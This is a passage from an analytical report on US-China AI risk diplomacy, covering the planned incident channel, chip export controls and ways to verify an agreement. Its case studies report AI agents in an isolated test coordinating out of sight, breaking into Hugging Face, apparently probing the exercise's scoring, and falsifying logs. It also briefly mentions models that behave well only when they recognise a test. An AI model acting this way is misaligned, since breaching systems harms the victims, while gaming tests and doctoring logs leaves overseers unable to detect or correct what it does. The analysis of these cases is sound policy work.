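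The Chinese side had more success getting its own vocabulary adopted. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, American officials had put "respect", a standard Chinese demand, in front of those two words. Both sides evidently paid close attention to the wording, so they probably left out the details of the channel because they had not agreed on them.

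Three omissions matter most:

- Who runs it. Neither government named an office, or even a ministry, to send and receive messages.
- Which incidents count. Neither text contains a definition, an example or a level of damage.
- What they would share. A government could send two lines saying that something had happened, or pass on the technical records that would help the other stop it.

There is also no starting date. Berkowitz pointed out the gaps about incidents and notifications on the day after the White House announcement.

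The Chinese ministry added, outside its eight points, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The published texts don't connect military crisis communication to the AI channel, so it is also unclear who should call whom if, for example, an American drone with AI software strayed into Chinese airspace. The armed forces might treat the incident as a matter for their own line, while civilian officials might think it belonged to the AI channel.

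### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Seven weeks after the announcement, he still spoke of the channel as something the governments were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

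An exchange on testing would be more useful than another general discussion of risk. It would need people from the CAC, which runs China's testing, not only trade negotiators.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi talks about risks and human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

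The governments therefore may not have fully kept their promise of another exchange by November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Korea Times had guessed in September that this meeting was the exchange the White House had in mind. If so, the presidents met the deadline but had little time for AI, because their hour also had to cover trade, drugs, fraud, migration and Taiwan. Xinhua did not report whether specialists met separately, who took part, or whether anyone discussed testing.

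Trade moved faster than AI, which seems to have been left for later. On the day of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that both sides may prefer to begin with something easy, such as farm goods, to build trust.

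Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. The presidents had already confirmed in September that they would meet for a fourth time at the December G20 summit, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

### Bessent's claim about military decisions

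On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Rediff quotes him. He described this as much bigger than a warning system, and added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

Those are two different rules. The first applies to any military decision, so it would require a person to be involved even when a ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile within seconds. The second applies only to "major" actions and would leave AI free to handle smaller ones. Bessent's terms "involved" and "major" also have no agreed meaning. A person who glances at a list of targets and presses a button would in a sense be involved, and so would the commander with six minutes.

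VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains such an agreement. When Head Topics published *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* shortly after the meeting, the White House had not yet released a readout, so for a time Bessent's interview was the only American account of the point.

That day, the leaders and Russia's president issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If Xi had firmly accepted a rule on AI and military decisions, his officials could have included it in that declaration or in their own readout, as they did with the nuclear sentence in 2024.

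Bessent may have mistaken one of Xi's general statements about human control for a promise about weapons. But China's armed forces would have a lot to lose from the broad version of the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He supports clear limits because wartime commanders may otherwise come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials would need such scenarios to decide which military decisions are "major".

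### Trump's objection to rules and Xi's appeal for coordination

The two presidents describe AI very differently. After the Washington summit, Trump said the United States would not put the brakes on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch. Xi asked for coordination each time and repeated that AI should stay under human control.

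A bilateral channel is still possible despite their disagreement, because a promise to report accidents doesn't limit what a country's companies may build. Trump seems to see it this way. At a press conference on 20 November, he said the United States and China could set up safeguards together, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead.

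Xi's acceptance of the channel isn't much evidence that he fears AI could threaten humanity. CNA noted in September that Trump had repeatedly dismissed such fears, yet he agreed to the same channel in the same week. Both men could simply have wanted to avoid mistaking a company's accident for an attack by the other country.

### How a warning would travel

Getting a warning from an American company to Beijing, or from a Chinese company to Washington, would take six steps.

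1. Detection. Someone notices that an AI system is doing damage. It may be the developer, the victim or an outside researcher.
2. Company report. The developer tells its own government what happened and which system was responsible.
3. Government assessment. Officials check the report, decide whether the danger is continuing and find out whether anyone abroad is affected.
4. Threshold. They compare the incident with an agreed standard to decide whether they must notify the other country.
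5. Message. An office with the authority to speak for the government sends the facts to its counterpart.
6. Reply. The other government confirms that it has the message, asks questions, and reports what it sees on its own networks.

Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. Without them, the channel would depend on companies choosing to tell their governments about embarrassing failures. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents are part of such a system, though they probably don't cover dangerous results in sealed tests.

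Analysts disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do major economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident. Under Triolo's standard, the governments would report incidents earlier, before anyone knows how much harm they will do. They would also send far more messages, and officials who receive a harmless alert every week may be slow to react to a serious one.

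Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government would hardly announce that its own hackers had used AI, although it might pass on a warning about criminals. Sisson says that communication about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems should quickly reach the two countries' leaders. A staff member on duty would then need permission to bypass several layers of officials, which is hard to imagine in either capital unless the leaders have arranged it beforehand.

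### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into another organisation's systems. Neither victim was Chinese, but considering what would have happened if they had been shows where a warning could be held up.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity exercise for AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the exercise's scoring worked. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

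Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

In a hypothetical case, the same attack hits a Chinese platform that hosts AI models. Its engineers notice the intrusion by 13 July and tell the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and the office alerts Beijing. Chinese officials see hundreds of well-coordinated intruders who cover their tracks and seem to come from the United States, so the obvious suspect is an American intelligence agency. For the next seven days, nobody in Washington can correct that impression, because the company responsible doesn't yet know what its agents have done.

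The channel could not begin to work as a warning system until 20 July. If OpenAI told the American government that day, and officials took one day to check the report and another to approve a message, Beijing would hear on 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. By then the Chinese government might have publicly accused the United States or ordered a response.

A strict deadline for company reports would barely have helped, since nearly all the delay came before OpenAI had anything to report. Letting the victim's government start the exchange would have been more useful. Beijing could have asked on 14 July whether a set of internet addresses belonged to an American test, and Washington could have passed the question to the few companies that run tests on that scale. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI took four days to connect it to its own agents. A question sent on 14 July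 might therefore have produced an answer by about 18 July, or sooner if OpenAI had monitored its agents better.

If each agent had its own identity, as Framework 3.0 recommends, a victim who could read it would know on the first day whom to ask. But agents that falsify logs may also find a way to hide their identities, so companies would have to keep the records where the agents cannot reach them.

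Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the reply. A government covering up a deliberate attack might also blame an accident during a company's test, and the finding about the agents' motive would sound especially strange to a security official. The best evidence would be the agents' messages and OpenAI's server records, but the agents had falsified some of it, and the rest could reveal how OpenAI builds and tests its most capable systems. METR's report might help, but it did not appear until 26 August, and Chinese officials might not trust an American investigator.

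### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

In the other, quieter incident, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. This incident took much longer to come out; the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | 20 July | By 10 September |
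| Longest known delay | 7 days from the end of the attack to its attribution | 84 days from the breach to the report to Australia |
| Main difficulty for a channel | Nobody knew whose agents they were | No warning reached the affected government for months |

Australia is a close American ally, so distrust between the governments can hardly explain the delay. The delay came at the first steps, before the governments could have exchanged any message. The two dates alone don't show how long OpenAI was unaware of the breach and how long it spent deciding what to say. If the company didn't know, it needed better monitoring, and if it did, a legal deadline for reporting would have helped.

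The threshold would also have been a problem if the portal had belonged to a Chinese health agency. The breach would have counted as an incident under Triolo's standard, because an agent had entered a system without permission, but it might not have counted under Chan's unless someone had suffered serious harm. American officials who wanted to avoid a quarrel would have had good reason to prefer Chan's standard.

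The timing would also have given officials on either side reasons to wait until Xi's visit to the White House was over. A report on 10 September would have come two weeks before that visit and ten days before the talks in New York. A fixed deadline, such as 24 hours after the government confirms the facts, would make it harder to delay.

Staying silent about the breach could do more damage than the breach itself. Chinese technicians might have found traces of the agent on their own in July and concluded that the Americans had hidden an attack. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to send a short first notice that leaves the cause open, followed by a fuller account. The first notice may turn out to be wrong, but a government that waits until it is certain can easily send it too late.

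In both cases, a company could check its own records. But if someone in a third country runs a Chinese open-weight model and its agents attack an American hospital, the developer may have no records at all. Beijing could truthfully reply that it knows nothing, and Washington could not easily tell whether Beijing was refusing to help.

### How far the channel can go

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and neither wants to give the other an advantage. He still sees some value in the dialogue, because each government could learn how the other understands the risks. The talks could also serve as a confidence-building measure, which lowers the danger of misunderstanding without limiting either country's technology.

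The other analysts VOA consulted hoped for more but didn't expect much more soon. Sisson didn't expect a major breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". He suggested that each country explain which dangers it sees and what it can do about them within its own system. That would not require China to accept American inspectors or the United States to discuss its chip rules.

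McGuire's argument is strong against a deal that slows either country down, and nothing in the Shenzhen readout weakens it. It is a weaker argument against going beyond the September text. Neither side would lose its place in the race by naming an office, defining an incident and holding a drill. The two governments could use the Medicare breach for the drill, since it is over and admitting that it happened would reveal no Chinese or American secrets.

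Protecting sensitive information will be harder. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts depends on how the governments protect what they share. A company that reports a failure reveals something about its model and perhaps about a weakness others could exploit. The government receiving the report could use a description of the weakness to defend its own networks or to attack someone else's. The two sides might agree to send only what the victim needs, such as the addresses the agents used, the systems they entered and whether the agents are still active, and to leave out how the model works.

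The channel could also suffer from being tied to the trade talks. The two countries have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, and the officials who would have to save it are the ones who created the AI dialogue. If the truce collapsed, China could suspend the AI dialogue, as it did the nuclear arms control talks in 2024. An unexplained attack would be most dangerous at such a time. A separate office with its own staff would be more likely to stay open.

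The best-known incidents so far have all involved American systems, so China could support the channel expecting to receive warnings rather than send them. That will change if a Chinese agent breaks into a foreign network. Beijing would then have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, possibly before anyone else had noticed. If it did so promptly, outsiders would learn more about how seriously China's leaders take loss of control than they have from any of the three meetings.

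## Chip export controls and mutual distrust

The best chips for training AI come from American designers, above all Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to them. This dispute does more than any other to make each government doubt the other's motives in talks on AI risk. Beijing suspects that Americans talk about safety to hold China back, while Washington suspects that China joins the talks to gain time and technology. The United States issued its newest controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they took effect on the day of the meeting.

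### From chip sales to rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, released the first rules on 7 October 2022. The legal publisher JD Supra says they directly target China's efforts to obtain, make and develop advanced chips. BIS has changed the rules many times since, often because Chinese companies or their suppliers had found ways around them.

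| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them | Nvidia designed slower chips for China |
| October 2023 | Lowered the limits and covered chips sent to third countries "for" companies with headquarters in China | Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Added more chipmaking tools and fast memory | Renting continued |
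| January 2025 | Published worldwide limits, the AI Diffusion Rule | The Trump administration never enforced them |
| January 2026 | Allowed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, under licence | Beijing let few of them in |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale renting to Chinese companies and for shipments to several more countries | China threatened countermeasures |

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, so the chips never enter China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced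 AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 newer, faster chips.

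According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. That gives them until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

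The rule's timing probably had more to do with politics in Washington than with the summit. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned days earlier over reports of a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies trying to spy on him. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks this controversy drove the rule. On 23 November Trump helped Huang get his job back, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chinese officials who see a single American plan behind the controls may be overestimating how well Washington coordinates its policy.

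### What China may buy, and what it accepts

Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 chip with an American licence, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Trump announced this policy in December 2025, after meeting Xi in South Korea, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect a month later.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting H200 chips to China. Exports may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country. Sellers can't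 easily avoid this detour, because BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for shipments from other countries, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing. The NDRC must approve each purchase separately, and it wants companies to support domestic chipmakers. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington had cleared Chinese buyers for up to 100,000 apiece (Goel, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*).

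By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips and others of the same generation to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

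Beijing's refusal is useful evidence because it meant giving up a lot of computing power. Laws on frontier AI often single out training runs that use at least 10^26 calculations for special attention. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 600,000 H200s could in principle do that many in about five days. Leaders who believed they were in a sprint to superintelligence are unlikely to have left those chips in storage. This fits better with Kristy Loke's view that Beijing hopes to win by spreading AI through the economy than with Johnson's view that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

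This evidence is limited because Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad for most of 2026, so refusing the H200 set them back less than it seems. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, Beijing also let in small batches to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. If the rule on renting chips works, Beijing will face a sharper choice between faster AI development now and independence later.

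### Threats and restraint

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. In December 2024 it responded to the Biden administration's latest chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In 2025 it also restricted rare earths during the dispute over tariffs, and the pressure helped persuade Washington to back down. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce that autumn, China suspended the mineral ban for a year.

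On 17 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said the new US rule on remote access to advanced chips departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry didn't say which promise the rule broke. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension did not end China's export controls. The ban on sales to American military users remains, and the new date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January.

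Beijing therefore left its threat in place but did not carry it out. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Chinese officials attribute the new controls to divisions within the administration and regard Trump as their best hope of stopping more. Retaliating on minerals would have damaged their relationship with him.

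### Have the two subjects stayed apart?

On paper, the two governments have kept chip controls separate from AI risk. The September agreement on the incident channel contains nothing about chips, and in its summary of the Shenzhen meeting, China asks for cooperation on AI risks without mentioning the new controls. Bessent also separated the subjects, saying the understanding he reported on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

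In practice the same people handle export controls and the AI dialogue. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and BIS said that his department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the November rule. Politico, cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, reported that he pushed the rule through himself. When Bessent proposes that the two countries exchange methods for testing models, his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, knows that Bessent has just cut off some of the computing power that Chinese companies use to build them.

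China has nevertheless changed its approach since 2024. At Geneva its officials quickly turned the discussion to export controls. In 2026 it agreed to a channel without getting any relief on chips, and no public report shows it suspending the AI dialogue after the November rule. This suggests that Beijing sees some value in the talks themselves, though it may just want to avoid upsetting Trump. Whether it will keep the AI talks separate from export controls will be clearer after the truce expires.

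### What Beijing suspects

The best evidence for Beijing's suspicion comes from the US government. In its December 2024 announcement *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed credit for having "hindered the PRC's ability to produce advanced semiconductors" and AI. Because the US government openly takes pride in slowing China's AI, it will find it hard to convince Chinese officials that its next proposed limit is only about safety.

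*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the October 2023 announcement from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the controls by citing the modernisation of China's armed forces. But the controls also affect ordinary business. The 750 chips at the November threshold would need more than ten years to do 10^26 calculations, so a rule meant only to stop the largest training runs could have set a far higher limit. BIS would reply that military users don't need frontier models and that companies could combine several small rentals.

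Another dispute, in May 2025, supported the Chinese view more strongly. American guidance said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, even if a Chinese company used them in China. BIS soon softened the wording to a warning about risks. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson replied that "tripping others won't make you run faster," as reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

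Chinese officials can also point to American safety advocates such as Dario Amodei, who called in a September essay for slower AI development and a continued American lead.

So Beijing has good reason to think that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI. American warnings about losing control may still be sincere, since Washington can fear AI and also want China to have less of it. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi give the same warnings in China, and they gain nothing from American chip controls.

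### What Washington suspects

American distrust starts with China's conduct in earlier talks. Xi still combines appeals for cooperation on AI with complaints about restrictions. The US allowed China to buy the H200 chip after a summit with Xi, so an American official might conclude that meetings with him lead to concessions on technology.

That example is weaker than it looks, because the permission came out of trade talks and months of lobbying by Huang, not a discussion of AI risk, and Beijing then refused most of the chips. No known session on AI risk has given China better chips. Talks on AI risk also don't give China much time, because the incident channel doesn't slow American companies down.

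The evidence that Chinese companies take American technology is stronger. American officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training models on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes supporting research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. The patterns show which chips a developer probably used, but not whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad. Renting them abroad appeared to be legal at the time.

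American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on a large number of another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls, so its account isn't neutral. If the account is right, Chinese developers can catch up partly by copying, and an American company that pauses to test a model gives them time to do so.

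Accusations of hacking do the most damage to trust. In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Chinese company, Sichuan Juxinhe, for its alleged part in Salt Typhoon, a campaign that broke into American telephone networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. China denies such charges. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since called Chinese models themselves "dangerous" because attackers use them. Beijing can answer that AI agents from an American company carried out the best-known AI break-in of 2026.

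These accusations give Washington good reason to protect its models and to doubt unverified promises. They are a weaker reason to avoid talks, because a government that expects more attacks has a greater need to distinguish them from accidents.

### Does a lead make safety affordable?

Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. Other supporters of the controls argue that a lead also gives companies time to make their models safe. A company nine months ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a model and still release it first. In their view, chip controls reduce the danger by keeping Chinese companies far enough behind for American companies to be careful.

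The argument depends on the leading country using its lead to work on safety. It may instead use the time to get further ahead, particularly if several American companies are competing with one another. The argument can't be the basis of an agreement, because China could make the same case for a Chinese lead and each government would be asking the other to trust it with the lead.

Export controls meant to preserve America's lead can also speed up China's progress. Chinese officials responded to the controls by spending more on domestic chips and restricting purchases of the foreign chips that the controls still allowed. Some Americans who want to stay ahead therefore oppose the controls. Nvidia argued in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) that the worldwide limits would squander America's advantage.

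The results so far don't clearly support either side. By the summer of 2026, Moonshot's K3 nearly matched the most advanced American models, according to Goel. The controls had evidently not kept China far behind, but China might have caught up sooner without them.

The controls may also affect how Chinese officials judge the danger of AI. If Kyle Chan is right that the danger seems distant to them because they lack computing power, the controls delay dangerous AI in China but also give its leaders less reason to worry about it.

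### Why beliefs about the danger matter

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on each side's estimate of the risk. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 5. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing, but there is a probability p/2 of a disaster in which both lose 100. If both race, each gains 5 and the probability of disaster is p.

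The table gives the average result for one country, after subtracting the expected cost of a disaster.

| What happens | Result for this country | If p is 1% | If p is 9% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 10 − 50p | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other races | −50p | −0.5 | −4.5 | −10 |
| Both race | 5 − 100p | 4 | −4 | −15 |

Whatever the other country does, racing brings a country 5 more points and adds 50p to its expected losses. The gain and the added loss are equal when p is 10 percent, so racing is the better choice below that and holding back is better above it.

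If the risk is 9 percent, both countries race and each loses 4 points on average, whereas with an agreement each could gain 5. Each could gain another half point by cheating, so they would need a way to check on each other. If the risk is 1 percent, an agreement is worth only 1 point to each country, and cheating is worth 4.5. Governments that think the danger is small therefore have little to gain from an agreement and a strong temptation to break it.

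Suppose one government thinks p is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. The confident one races and expects to gain 9.5. The worried one holds back and expects to lose 10. If the worried government could persuade its rival that p is 20 percent, both would hold back and the worried government would gain 5, an improvement of 15 points.

A cynical government would also benefit from spreading fear. If it privately believed the risk was 1 percent but persuaded its rival that the risk was 20 percent, the rival would hold back and the cynical government would race alone, raising its own result from 4 to 9.5. Because honest and dishonest governments both have a reason to warn of disaster, Washington and Beijing can learn very little from each other's warnings alone. Each could learn more from evidence it can examine itself, such as the records of an AI agent that escaped a test, or from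 seeing the other slow down to its own disadvantage.

In the model, governments choose once between racing and stopping, whereas real governments adjust their speed over years and can reward each other's restraint. The model also leaves out companies, which make many of the decisions, and other countries, which can race too. It assumes the two sides start out equal, which they don't, and it doesn't allow the side that is ahead to use its lead for safety.

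Its most doubtful assumption is that losing the race does a country no harm. Paul Triolo thinks Chinese leaders may see falling behind as a threat to their country's existence, and some Americans feel the same about China winning. Suppose a country loses 40 points if it is left behind. At a risk of 20 percent, it now loses 50 by holding back alone but only 15 by racing alongside its rival. It does best to match its rival, whether that means racing or holding back. Fear of AI is then not enough to stop a government from racing, because it also needs to know what its rival is doing.

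### What each side could check

Suppose the two countries agreed that neither would train a model using more than 10^27 calculations without first telling the other and testing for dangerous abilities. They could try to verify compliance in four ways, none of which would be enough alone.

They could start by counting chips, since the number a country owns limits how much training it can do. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of maximum speed, would need nearly ten months for a run of that size, so a government with no larger site could hardly complete one secretly in a few weeks. A count would show each country's total computing power, but not what anyone was using it for.

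Some of the records already exist. Under the November rule, American companies that want to ship chips to the five listed countries without a licence must report the product, quantity, destination and computing power every month. Chips made in China would be harder to count, because Americans have no access to the factories' records. Chips could also be built to report their location, but Beijing would probably see this as spying. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking features, the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors".

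Inspectors could visit data centres to confirm the count. Large sites are hard to hide because of their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can find many of them. Inspectors could check the number of chips and the speed of the connections between them, which helps to show whether the site can train one very large model. They would also learn about the site's layout and security, which would be useful to anyone planning an attack. The methods for counting are fairly ready, but neither government has offered to admit the other's inspectors, and an inspector can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. Third countries might introduce checks first. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

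Governments could also require developers to report large training runs, which would give the other side notice that a powerful new model was coming. Reporting would also reveal to competitors how much a company was spending and roughly when to expect the result. The European Union already requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The United States required reports above 10^26 under an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. China has no such rule yet but could introduce one quickly.

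It is hard to check whether a report is true. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later review the developer's training records and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could expose a false report without making the model public, but inspectors would still need a secure place to examine it. No rival countries have used such a system. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

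Shared tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. The two countries could agree on a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and each could run them on its own models. Companies and safety institutes already run such tests, so an exchange of methods could begin soon. But the results would reveal what each side's best models can do in a cyberattack, and a developer could use the tasks to train a model to pass. A government might also test a weaker model than its best, or a model might behave well only because it recognised the test.

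Americans can download many Chinese models and test them without asking anyone, because the weights are open. The research on Blackwell chips suggests they can also learn something about how developers trained those models. Chinese researchers can't examine the leading American models in this way because American companies keep the weights secret. Beijing could reasonably ask for some access in return, though the companies would worry about distillation.

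Export controls make the simplest method, counting chips, harder to use. A Chinese company that declared smuggled Blackwell chips would be admitting to the smuggling, and could lose its American suppliers or face sanctions. It would have a strong incentive to leave them out, so the count would miss some of the most powerful chips in the country. Washington could promise not to punish companies for chips they declared by a certain date, but it would then be forgiving the evasion that its November rule was meant to stop, and Congress would probably object.

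## The United Nations, the AI summits and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave the other 191 members of the United Nations without a say. Since 2023, China has courted many of them at AI summits, at the UN, and through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The texts China has signed or declined to sign, and WAICO itself, show what kinds of international rules it might accept.

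### What China signs

| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored |
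| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Paris statement on inclusive AI | February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel | February 2026 | For | Against |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and mentioned unintended problems of control. China had thus endorsed a warning about control almost three years before Xi gave his own in Shanghai. But its delegate, the vice science minister Wu Zhaohui, used his speech to ask for an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China,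 backed state testing of new models before release.

In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. China didn't sign, more likely because it would have been joining a process run by American allies than because its experts doubted the dangers. TC260's first framework, released four months later, also described AI that copies itself and seeks power.

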